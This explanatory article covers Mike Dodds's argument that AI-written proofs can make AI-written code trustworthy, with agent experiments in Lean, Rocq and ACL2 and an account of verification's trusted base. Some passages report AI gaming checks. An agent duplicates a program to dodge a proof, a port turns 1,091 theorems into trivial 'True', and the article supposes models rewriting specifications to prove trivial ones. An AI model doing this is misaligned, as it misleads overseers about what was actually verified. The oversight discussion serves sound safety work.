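# Mike Dodds on whether AI-assisted formal verification can make AI-written code trustworthy

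## Mike Dodds and the case for checking AI's code by proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement in every case the mathematics covers. Engineers have applied it to little besides cryptographic code, operating system kernels and compilers, because experts need months or years to write the proofs. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the research company Galois in Portland, Oregon, has argued since 2024 that AI can greatly reduce that work. Language models now write more code than people can review. If he is right, proofs would let users rely on that code without trusting the model that wrote it.

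Dodds came to the subject from academic logic. According to Galois' staff page *Mike Dodds*, he received a PhD from the University of York in 2008, spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge and lectured at York from 2012 until he joined Galois in 2017. His academic work dealt with separation logic, a way of reasoning about which parts of memory code may access, and with concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. Galois does contract research for clients such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and DARPA, the US military's research agency. At Galois, Dodds led the verification of core cryptographic code in AWS-LibCrypto, built reference parsers (programs that read a file format) for the PDF Association, and developed tools that translate old C code into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. He has also taken part in many sales calls, and much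 of his case about AI starts from what clients were willing to pay for.

### What a proof adds to a test

A tester can check a file-compression program by compressing a few thousand files, decompressing them and comparing the results with the originals. This takes little effort, and any mismatch reveals a bug, but if every file comes back intact, the tester has learned only about those files. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, uses the example of lean-zip, a compression program written in the language Lean, which comes with a proof that decompression returns the original data for any data and any compression setting. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving wrote both the program and the proof, according to Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*.

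The requirement that the data come back unchanged is a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. In *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, Dodds (2022) identifies two properties that commercial clients care about: safety, which means the program never crashes or corrupts memory, and functional correctness, which means the code computes the same thing as a reference description, such as that of an encryption algorithm. These properties guard against different attacks. A memory error may let an intruder take over the machine, while an encryption routine that computes the wrong function may expose messages without crashing. A proof also holds only under the conditions in its specification. If the specification assumes that an input is positive and another part of the system passes in a negative number, the proof guarantees nothing about what happens next.

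A proof can't go through all possible inputs one at a time, so it usually needs an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout a loop or a program's run. The prover shows that the condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, so it always holds. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe verifying a small operating system kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted access to the hardware. They give the example of a list in which each item points to both the next item and the previous one. An invariant might state that every back link points to the right item. The proof has to show that the code that edits the list preserves this invariant, and that no other pointer operation in the kernel damages the list by accident. About 80% of the properties they proved concerned preserving invariants.

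People write such arguments in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle in which a proof is a piece of code. The proof assistant may help find the proof, but one small component, the proof checker, determines whether the finished proof is valid. An SMT solver settles a restricted kind of logical question, typically about numbers, bits or arrays, with no human guidance. Galois's own toolkit uses SMT solvers for the routine steps of a proof and leaves the hard ones to engineers. Dodds warns that a minor change in the code sometimes stops a solver from completing a proof.

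In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a talk from the University of Tartu, Vojdani (2026) compares the strengths and weaknesses of testing, formal verification and language model agents. Testing produces concrete counterexamples but cannot show that bugs are absent. Formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs but requires a lot of modelling work. Vojdani lists the weakness of language model agents as "makes stuff up".

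### Guess and check

That weakness matters surprisingly little for writing proofs because of the way proof assistants have always worked, which Dodds (2024) diagrams in *Proofs in the Wild*. On the trusted side, someone writes the specification and a world model, which is a formal description of the programming language, the hardware and whatever else the program's behaviour depends on. On the untrusted side, a searcher, which Dodds jokingly describes as a computing cluster of graduate students, writes a proof script, a candidate argument that the program meets the specification under that world model. The checker takes the script, the specification and the world model, applies the rules of logic, and returns "verified" or "failed". If the check fails, the searcher tries again.

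Dodds calls this guess and check. Guessing takes a lot of effort, is partly random and is hard to audit, while checking takes little effort, is easy to audit and gives the same answer every time. He points out that many other programming tools work this way. For example, a programmer adds types to a program and a type checker tests whether they fit, or someone guesses an invariant and a verifier tests whether it holds.

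If a language model replaces the graduate students, the checker is still the same program, working from the same specification and the same world model. It never used any information about who wrote the script, so an accepted proof gives the same assurance as when a person wrote it. The model's quality does affect the cost of finding a proof. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a proof takes 1/*p* attempts and costs *c*/*p* on average. At the same price per attempt, a model that gets one attempt in a hundred right therefore costs a hundred times as much as one that never fails, but its failed attempts do no harm. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues that hallucinated nonsense does not matter, because the checker rejects it and forces the agent to retry.

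Dodds saw a further advantage in that a checker reliably separates right proofs from wrong ones, so developers can let a model generate proofs, keep the ones that pass and train on them. In 2024 he cited AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, as early evidence.

The reasoning seems sound, provided that the checker is correct and the searcher cannot alter anything on the trusted side of the diagram. Developers have put a lot of work into the checker. Klein and colleagues note that Isabelle can export a proof for a small, separate program to check again. A project presentation, Lean (2026), lists independent checkers for Lean written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A disagreement between them exposes a bug. These precautions matter more with AI than they did with graduate students, because a model that makes thousands of attempts, and whose training rewards whatever the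 checker accepts, is much more likely to find a flaw.

The specification looks like the weaker point. A model allowed to edit it could replace a demanding requirement with a trivial one and prove that, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. Even without such a swap, someone has to get the requirement right. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to writing specifications and counts this as progress, since that is far quicker than writing proofs by hand. Dodds, who titled a 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist*, is less optimistic.

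### Why so little software has a proof

Dodds guessed in 2024, with low confidence, that US industry employed fewer than a thousand engineers who focus on proof. He sorts the tools companies use into three kinds.

Fully automated program analysis looks for one category of bug, such as memory errors in the case of Facebook's Infer, across an enormous amount of code. Infer can analyze millions of lines and ordinary engineers can run it, but tools of this kind raise false alarms, miss real bugs and handle only very limited properties. Model checking turns an entire small system, such as a processor's arithmetic unit, into one logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver. This is automatic and exhaustive, but infeasible for large systems. For a mid-sized, intricate system that has to be right, such as a kernel, companies need what Dodds calls "white glove" verification, in which experts build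 the proof by hand in a proof assistant. This gives extremely high confidence and can prove very deep properties, but it costs a great deal per line of code, and later changes to the code are just as expensive.

The usual example of that expense is seL4, the kernel that Klein and colleagues verified. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and takes 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. Kleppmann, using a figure of 20 person-years, calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. Other accounts give different totals because they count different things. In its slides, NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the team worked, counted 12 person-years for verifying the kernel itself, 10 for the general frameworks it needed and about 25 for the whole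 project. It also estimated that a repeat would take only 6.

By some comparisons, this was not expensive. NICTA compared the project's $6 million cost with the $87 million it would take to certify software to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Verification also found 160 bugs in the C code, where testing had found 16. That is a bargain for a buyer who needs that much assurance anyway, but hardly anyone does, and Dodds's account of the market starts from that point.

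In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an essay for Galois, Dodds places every possible project on a chart of cost against benefit. Each client has a break-even line, and projects that fall short of it do not happen. In his experience, engineers who avoid verification are mostly rational, because the benefits of most projects would not justify the cost. He dismisses the theory that they avoid it because they are ignorant of it or set in their ways.

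Part of the trouble is that a team can write definitions and lemmas for months and have little to show until it proves the main theorem, whereas a few tests will find a few bugs on the first day. Worse, many clients put almost no value on extra correctness, because they already expect bugs and have planned for them. One maker of high-assurance systems believed that better reliability would not win it any sales, but it cared a good deal about the burden of compliance testing, which it had to do before it could sell anything.

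It is also hard to estimate how much work a proof will take. Verifying two algorithms in AWS-LibCrypto took experienced Galois engineers about nine person-months. The team also proved one set of theorems twice, first for fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two versions look almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. Clients may also not understand what they have bought. Galois gave AWS a page of 30 or 40 caveats on what its proofs meant. Dodds has seen such caveats gradually dropped as the news passes up a client's hierarchy, until the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Proof is therefore mostly "gold plating", a last layer on code that its owners have already tested and audited for years.

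Cheap proof search would remove some of these obstacles but not others. It would reduce the labour in white-glove work, and if a proof took days instead of years, clients would not have to wait so long for the benefit. But it would not help clients understand a theorem, and those who place no value on extra correctness would still pay nothing for it. In the essay, Dodds suspected that raising the benefit might be easier than lowering the cost. But in the abstract for *What works and doesn't selling formal methods in industry*, an autumn 2025 talk on the same theme, Dodds (2025) promised to explain why AI "will probably change everything".

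A year later there was good evidence that the cost of verification had fallen. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 script. That ratio overstates the achievement, because the seL4 theorem covers the kernel's whole behaviour while Claude's theorems cover particular security properties, and a longer proof isn't a better one. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone paying for 123 such projects at 2009 prices.

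### When proof is cheap

Dodds made the broadest version of his argument in an April 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* In the abstract (Dodds, 2026), he points out that three AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that one of them, Aristotle from the company Harmonic, did it by constructing formal proofs in Lean. By January 2026, a group of cooperating AI systems had also solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems with the help of Lean. Engineers use the same tool to prove that code behaves correctly, and Dodds thinks the difficulty of the mathematical reasoning has limited them. If that reasoning becomes easy, engineers could eliminate entire classes of bugs at scale, guarantee that safety-critical code behaves as intended, and verify generated code as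 fast as models write it.

AI's progress in mathematics carries over to some parts of software verification more easily than to others. An olympiad problem is already stated, but with software somebody usually has to write the specification and the world model before the search for a proof can start. Dodds drew this distinction in 2024, when he listed proofs that take little effort under "what's close" and specifications and world models under "what's far".

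The lecture abstract ends with the larger claim that the software most in need of verification may be AI systems themselves, which are growing more capable and more opaque while people give them more power over consequential decisions. Dodds and Evan Miyazono, who started the organisation Atlas Computing, call the general approach scalable formal oversight, which means using formal proof to check the work of AI systems that people cannot review unaided. Miyazono had given talks under similar titles, including *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications* and, in 2024, *Formal Scalable Oversight*. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, which credits the two with the term, uses it for any scheme that would "put AI in a box" by formal means. The intended targets are models that are very useful and possibly misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from their users' goals.

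In the simplest case, a model delivers a program along with a proof, a person reads the specification, and the checker verifies the proof. This is guess and check again, except that the model making the guesses may be working against the user. The method still works because it never depended on the model being competent or well-intentioned. However, it applies only to the code that an AI system hands over, and only where someone can state the requirement formally. Proving the AI system itself safe is much harder. In 2024, Dodds ranked kinds of software by how hard they are to specify. He ranked a general conversational AI as the hardest, and industry had working examples only from the two easiest levels, cryptographic algorithms and operating systems.

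## AI agents as proof writers

Guess and check makes wrong proofs harmless, but it is useful only if the AI can find a right one at a price somebody will pay. In 2024, Dodds had little evidence about whether it could, beyond olympiad mathematics. In 2025 he tried the approach on his own research, and described the results that September in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was far better at writing Lean proofs than he had expected, but he thought the job had taken longer than it would have by hand.

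### Formalizing an old paper

Dodds taught himself Lean that year and found it more frustrating than any other kind of tool he had used. He installed a few models that researchers had tuned for theorem proving, but in a quick and, he admits, unsystematic trial none of them really helped. Such a model takes one theorem that somebody has already stated in Lean and looks for a proof. Formalization, the job of turning informal mathematics into something a proof assistant can check, involves a good deal more. Dodds divides it into five kinds of work:

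1. working out which concepts and theorems the theory needs
2. expressing those concepts in Lean's syntax, types and libraries
3. breaking large theorems into lemmas, which are smaller and easier to prove
4. proving the individual theorems
5. finding out why Lean has rejected something

In practice these are hard to separate. Dodds once set out to prove that an operation was associative, meaning that the grouping of its inputs doesn't affect the result. The operation wasn't associative, because of the type he had chosen to represent the data. He considered rearranging other theorems to avoid needing the property, found that he did need it, and had to replace the type along with the definitions and proofs that used it. Problems like this frustrated him much more often than proving any single theorem did. They looked to him like software engineering, so he tried a tool made for software engineers.

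A chatbot typically gives one answer to one request, while a coding agent breaks the request into steps, edits files, runs tools and reacts to their output. If a user asks why a theorem seems unprovable, Claude Code can find the file, run Lean, read the errors, look up the definitions involved, propose a fix and run Lean again to check it.

Dodds gave the agent "Deny-Guarantee Reasoning", a 2009 paper he wrote with three co-authors. It presents a logic for programs that run several threads at once, in which permissions control what each thread may do. The mathematics is not especially complex, but Dodds had forgotten almost all the details. Starting from an empty folder, he had the agent convert the paper to plain text and write a plan for formalizing it. He then acted as a project manager, telling the agent to begin the next stage and reviewing its work. The agent first stated each theorem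 with a placeholder for the proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. Later it replaced the placeholder with a real proof, ran the build, read the error messages and revised until the build passed. Dodds avoided writing any Lean himself, except to fix a few awkward syntax errors.

Dodds thinks this worked partly because Lean is strict. Lean rejects any step that does not follow and reports what went wrong, which is exhausting for a person but gives an agent detailed feedback on every attempt. About halfway through, he installed an add-on that let the agent inspect the state of an unfinished proof, search the code and run small tests, and the agent's proofs got noticeably better. He suggests that tools for agents should perhaps be stricter than tools for people and give more detail about each failure.

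When Dodds wrote the essay, the agent had completed about half of the plan. He reports 2,535 lines of Lean in total and about 1,232 lines of proof, and says that definitions make up more than 60% of the code.

### Why it took longer than by hand

The agent's performance varied a lot from one request to the next. In a few "miracles", it got a large, complex task right the first time. More typically, its first attempt went in the right direction but needed one or more further rounds with Dodds. Fairly often it kept trying much the same strategy on one error, particularly after a change to one of the theory's core types. Occasionally it made a shallow mistake and failed to correct it over several rounds. Many of these were syntax errors, perhaps because Lean's syntax messages are less informative than its other messages.

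The agent rarely made what Dodds calls "deep persistent mistakes", but they are the main reason he thinks he would have been faster alone. The agent would misunderstand a concept without causing a build error in Lean, so Dodds didn't notice. It then wrote the misunderstanding into comments in the code, read those comments in later rounds, and built more code on them. Undoing this took a lot of time and required experience with theorem proving. Waiting was also a nuisance, because each request took five or ten minutes, which was too short to start on anything else.

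Dodds didn't formalize the paper a second time by hand, so the comparison is an impression. Such impressions can be badly wrong. Dodds mentions a study by the evaluation group METR in which programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But his explanation is convincing, because guess and check has a real gap. Lean verifies that a theorem follows from the definitions, so if a definition of "permission" captures the wrong idea, the theorems about it may be valid but about the wrong thing. Dodds trusts the theorems in his formalization but is much less sure of the definitions, which somebody would have to audit one by one.

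A month later he tried ACL2, an older theorem prover that he had never used and expected to be poorly represented in the model's training. Dodds reports that in about four hours, using only prompts, he produced more than 50 proofs translated from the textbook series *Software Foundations*, as well as a server that lets an agent keep an ACL2 session open. This counts against the idea that Claude Code could write Lean only because its training included so much Lean. It is weaker evidence about hard proofs, because the textbook already specified what to prove, so the design decisions that had taken Dodds so much time in Lean hardly arose.

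Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* goes much further with the same textbook series. Without human help, models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in the first volume, *Logical Foundations*, and proved the translations correct. Theorem Labs' staff solved six very hard statements in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job.

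### When the code changes

A proof depends on the exact definitions it uses, so changing them can break the proof even if the theorem is still true. Suppose a program stores a table as a list of names and values, and a proof works through the list one entry at a time. A programmer then replaces the list with a finite map, which assigns values to finitely many names and has no order. The proof no longer has a first entry to start from, and every lemma proved this way needs a new proof. The change may still be worth making, because some theorems become true only after it. For example, merging two tables that share no names produces different lists depending on which table comes first, but always the same map.

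Dodds made this kind of change when he replaced an unsuitable type, moving the whole formalization to finite maps. Claude Code did the rewriting, but its first attempt took an approach that didn't work, and he closely supervised the second. He judged the task to be at the edge of what the agent could do.

By early 2026, AI agents could do more. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes a new borrow checker for Move, a language for programs that handle money on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs in which a reference might outlive the data it points to. One of the team, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, worked with Claude Code to prove in Lean that a program that passes the checker will never use such a dangling reference. The agent was best at repairing proofs. When Sergey added vectors (variable-length lists)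 to the language, it updated more than 30 files in a day, because they all needed much the same change.

Adding enumerated types, whose values can take one of several forms, required five days. Here the agent proposed a way of encoding the values that did not solve the underlying problem, and Sergey had to design a different one. The difference between one day and five seems to me*—*

and Sergey's account bears this out*—*to be the difference between repeating a known pattern and finding a new idea.

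Other users report much the same. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes building a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, in the proof assistant Rocq. Spiwack wrote the specifications and left nearly all the code and every proof to an agent. When the code changed, the agent fixed the broken proofs, adding missing lemmas in other files where needed. If it concluded that something was unprovable, it produced a counterexample. It also cheated, once duplicating the entire program to avoid proving that a reorganized version was correct.

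Reports on larger projects suggest the same, but give less detail. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues give what they call an anecdotal account of using agents for tasks that included porting and refactoring. Spiwack cites Swamy's port of a verified garbage collector between two versions of the language F*, which still took a lot of labour but considerably less than a manual port. Microsoft engineers keep rewriting a cryptographic library for particular processors, and according to Lean's presentation, which gives no figures, the proofs adapt to the rewrites.

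### The forecast, a year on

In 2025 Dodds wrote that AI models might soon prove theorems as well as human experts or better. He based this on METR's measurements, which showed that agents could not yet carry out very long tasks but were improving quickly with each new model.

Dodds's complaint about speed was out of date within months. In February 2026 a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, asked Claude Code to prove one of the compiler's transformations correct, a proof the developer had attempted by hand and set aside. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the agent wrote 7,800 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours, sometimes running unattended overnight. The developer pointed it at each next goal and explained the reasoning when it got stuck, but wrote no proof code. The same developer had spent several months on a comparable proof by hand. This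 is a better comparison than Dodds had, but it somewhat favors the agent, which could use that earlier proof as a model.

The Move proof copied less from existing work, since no pen-and-paper version existed. It came to 39,000 lines of Lean, of which about 23,000 were soundness proofs, and the main phase took 27 working days. According to Lean's presentation, the work would have taken five or six months without AI, which makes the agent four or five times as fast. Nowacki and colleagues estimate a person-year, which makes it eight or nine times as fast, and they conjecture that the agent reduces the effort for an expert by a factor of ten or more. Even the lowest of these estimates supports the opposite conclusion from Dodds's.

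Agents also need less supervision than Dodds had to provide. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how ten agents built a small programming language over a weekend, with 52 theorems about it and five verified compiler optimizations. De Moura wrote none of the code. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that an internal Anthropic model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using several dozen agents and limited high-level input from people. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years. The project was mathematics rather than software, but it shows that agents can sustain a long formalization.

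*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports the most thorough test of AI agents on proofs about software. The test used Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Proving one lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days. Claude Code proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, and all 217 in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library. In *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker* (2026), Sergey had named Iris-style proofs as an area where AI might do less well.

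That doubt may still be partly justified. The developers of Iris had already chosen the definitions, stated the lemmas and published proofs of them, which the model may have seen in training. Kan and colleagues also asked the agent to prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to an unfinished Lean version of Iris. It proved all of them, but the design was already in place there too.

The autumn's industrial results are much larger in scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, at 239 entry points in the 123 open-source libraries, the code does not crash on any permitted input under 64 megabytes. The proofs hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Engineers had already tested these entry points with fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it generated inputs, and the project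 turned those tests into specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs ran to about 600,000 lines per program, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

In June 2026, Lean's developers described verifying the Signal messaging protocol and its code as a moonshot. By November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) had reported in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, in more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the output at 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

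Dodds's forecast has largely come true where somebody has fixed the definitions and stated the theorem, but agents still need human help choosing the definitions. Sergey estimates that human steering took about 30% of the effort on Move, and most of it went into decisions about representation and invariants. The agent proposed most of the 35 clauses in the main invariant, but Sergey had to decide which to keep. On unfamiliar problems, the agent often tried to prove something false instead of looking for a different approach. An undated account from Fiducia describes a similar failure on a Rocq proof about borrowing. Claude tried at least a dozen versions of one argument, then wrote about 1,200 lines of case analysis that left two cases open, and only then proposed changing the representation.

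Someone must also still do the audit that Dodds dreaded, but there are now ways to make it easier. Because the agent had generated most of the Move definitions, Sergey tested them. The formal checker had to agree with the real one on 156 programs from the Move compiler's own test suite, and the formal model of execution had to give the right outcome on 31. For each of those 31, Lean also confirmed that the theorem's assumptions could hold, since a theorem whose assumptions can never hold is true but useless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly advises mathematicians that AI-generated Lean code provides an important signal only after some tests, which in many cases nobody has yet done systematically.

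### The bitter lesson

Dodds's experiment led him to expect that tools with no particular knowledge of formal methods will make much of the field's clever, careful work obsolete. He was applying the argument of computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. His own evidence was thin. A general coding agent had helped him, while a few specialized models he tried briefly had not.

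Kan and colleagues provide much better evidence. Earlier AI provers for Rocq followed strategies that their designers had fixed in advance, such as predicting one proof step at a time or splitting each goal into smaller ones. They proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their benchmarks. Claude Code, with no prescribed strategy, proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. The comparison is not quite fair because most of the earlier systems used weaker models, and these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from its freedom to choose a strategy. But even if the gain comes mainly from a better model, the result still favors general models over provers with built-in strategies.

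Specialized work can still make proofs cheaper. *RAIN* (2026), a proof-writing agent designed for Rocq, beats earlier Rocq systems but is only competitive with strong general coding agents, though it costs less. The saving matters because Spiwack usually used up a week's allowance of model time in under two days, and guessed that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. Cheaper models gave disastrous results. Spiwack found the process considerably faster than writing a program and its proof by hand. For a client who never wanted a proof, though, the relevant comparison is with just writing the program, and Spiwack thought the process was probably slower than that.

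Dodds expected agents to need many of the same tools as people for breaking down, analysing and debugging proofs, and this part of his forecast has also held up. Kan and colleagues imposed no proof strategy, but they gave the agent a program that ran the checker, returned the failing step and the remaining goal, and allowed up to thirty attempts at each lemma. The program also blocked placeholders, new axioms and changes to the lemma. Anthropic's first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and the company credits its later success to an open-source tool that helps agents choose their next step. One of de Moura's agents was stuck until he told it to read the documentation for `grind`, Lean's built-in proof automation.

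## From the proof to real C and Rust programs

Those agents wrote their proofs in Lean and Rocq, but most of the software people depend on is in languages such as C, Java and Rust. A proof assistant can't process a C file directly. A person or a tool first has to define, in the proof assistant's language, what the program does when it runs. The theorem is then about that definition, not the running program.

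Vojdani demonstrates this with a function that returns the absolute value of a number. The verified version is in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier proved that the result is never negative. Vojdani then compared it with an ordinary Java version on 1,000 inputs. The two disagreed on one input, −2,147,483,648, for which the Dafny function returned 2,147,483,648 and the Java function returned the negative input unchanged.

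The Dafny proof is about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. A Java integer has 32 bits and runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest number should give 2³¹, which is one more than the maximum. Java negates a number by flipping all its bits and adding one. In binary, the lowest number is a 1 followed by 31 zeros. Flipping the bits gives a 0 followed by 31 ones, and adding one gives back the original number.

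A tester who drew 1,000 random inputs would have about one chance in 4.3 million of hitting this case, so the test has to include extreme values deliberately. Vojdani suggests either weakening the guarantee to allow that one negative result or forbidding that one input. Either is fine as long as the choice is explicit in the specification.

### What a proof takes for granted

Real projects depend on many more assumptions than this. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Their 237,000 lines of Lean establish that the code follows the published standards and never panics, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. They also list what they had to trust:

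- the translator, a pair of programs called Charon and Aeneas that turn Rust code into Lean definitions
- the language semantics built into that translation, meaning the rules for what each Rust construct does
- hand-written descriptions of some library functions and special processor instructions
- the Rust compiler, which turns the same source code into machine code
- the code that calls the library, which must respect the conditions in the theorems
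- the operating system and hardware, which must behave as the compiler expects
- Lean's own proof checking, where Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exposed a bug that let a bogus proof appear checked.

The theorems also don't cover timing. An attacker can sometimes learn a secret key by measuring how long encryption takes. The SymCrypt code is written to prevent this, but Microsoft has to test the compiled program for such leaks separately.

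Bugs do turn up in these places. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Kiran Gopinathan describes looking for bugs in lean-zip, the verified compression program. The theorem Gopinathan quotes covers inputs smaller than a gigabyte. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and then give up early, and had the agent test the code with standard bug-finding tools. In 105,823,818 test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs.

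One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can set *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and in 64-bit arithmetic the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and the program tries to read far more into them. This is an integer overflow, as in the absolute-value function. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, which nobody had proved any theorems about. It tried to reserve as much memory as the file specified, without checking the size, and crashed.

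This is a good result for the proofs, since many runs failed to break the verified code. The runtime bug is more worrying than the header bug because it affected every version of Lean 4 released by then, although one fix repairs it for everyone. The header bug was avoidable. The header code is the first to handle an untrusted file, so it arguably needed a proof more than the compression code did.

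Engineers can shrink the trusted base by verifying a program at a later stage of compilation. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled RISC-V code, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. But someone has to model the processor, and the theorem covers only that build. The same library compiled for an Intel laptop needs its own proof.

Another option is to verify the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq, that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source allows. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one expert directing AI agents moved CompCert's core to Lean in about six weeks. Most of what must be trusted without proof stayed the same, including the definitions of C and assembly and the unverified programs that run before and after the core, from the preprocessor to the linker.

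The port also showed that a translation can build successfully and still be badly wrong. The first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove and establishes nothing about a compiler. Reviewers caught this by comparing the Lean statements with the Rocq originals, before other agents spent weeks on the proofs.

### Writing down what C means

All of this assumes that somebody can define the language, which is surprisingly hard for C. If a C program negates the 32-bit integer −2³¹, the language standard places no limits on what happens next. Compilers take advantage of this "undefined behaviour" to make programs faster. The standard is also unclear in places, and working code sometimes relies on behaviour that the standard doesn't guarantee.

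Dodds's example of a good model is Cerberus, which covers a substantial part of C. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cerberus* project page, it grew out of a student dissertation in 2010–11. To find out what C programmers rely on in practice, the team wrote 42 questions about pointers and memory in 2013. Answering them properly took hours of in-person discussion, so only 16 experts took part. A shorter survey in 2015 drew 323 responses, many from compiler and operating system developers. The team was still submitting proposals to the C standards committee in 2022.

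Dodds puts the work at "several person-years", which seems low for a project with at least six developers over more than a decade. Better proof search would have saved little of that time, because the hard part was finding out what people meant by C and getting them to agree. But a language only has to be modeled once. Two later verification tools for C, CN and RefinedC, reuse parts of Cerberus, so the modeling effort per verified program falls as more people build on it. Dodds's pessimism about world models is therefore less convincing for languages and processors than for, say, human biology.

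### What Rust already guarantees

In the same 2024 talk, Dodds listed projects that cheap proofs might make affordable. Engineers could convert tens of millions of lines of C to memory-safe code, add proved security boundaries to old systems, and use coding tools that produce a proof with each change. They might even add proofs to an operating system the size of Linux. He thought all of these were already possible in a sense, but much too expensive.

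A security boundary is attractive because it limits the damage from unverified code. If the kernel keeps two programs out of each other's memory, an attacker who takes over one can't simply read the other's memory. Dodds cites a DARPA project that flew an unmanned helicopter with a controller built on the seL4 kernel, and the helicopter resisted an attack by a team of hired hackers. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* (2026) still recommends proofs for memory isolation and access control, but describes the available tools as fragmented and hard to deploy at scale.

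Moving C code to Rust prevents many memory errors without a proof assistant. Every value in Rust has one owner, and other code has to borrow it. Like Move's borrow checker, Rust's rejects any borrow that might outlive the value. It also allows either any number of read-only borrows at once or a single borrow that can change the value. Code that passes can't use memory after freeing it or let two threads change the same data without coordination. The compiler runs this check every time it compiles the program. The check does not establish that the program computes the right answer or won't panic.

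Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code `unsafe`, where they can follow raw pointers, which are plain memory addresses as in C, and call functions written in C. The compiler can't tell whether these operations are safe, so the programmer has to get them right. Lean's developers attribute about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code, and note that the conditions for using it safely appear only in comments.

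This matters a lot for old C programs. Galois helped develop C2Rust, which automatically translates almost any C code into Rust but keeps the raw pointers. *Heimdall* (2026) describes the output as functionally correct but "pervasively unsafe". To produce safe Rust, a tool must work out what each pointer is for, and Galois has tried using language models for this.

### Asking a model about pointers

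In November 2024, Mark Tullsen, Stuart Pernsteiner and Dodds tested whether GPT-4o could tell which function arguments may safely be null, meaning that they point to nothing (*Function Argument Nullability Using an LLM*, Galois). An ordinary Rust reference can never be null, so a translator needs this information to choose the right type.

They ran the model on lighttpd, a web server, and compared its answers with those of C2Rust's existing analysis. The two agreed on 535 of 849 arguments. The team inspected 14 of the disagreements by hand and found the model right in eight. It was right in all six cases where it alone ruled out null, but in only two of the eight where it alone allowed null.

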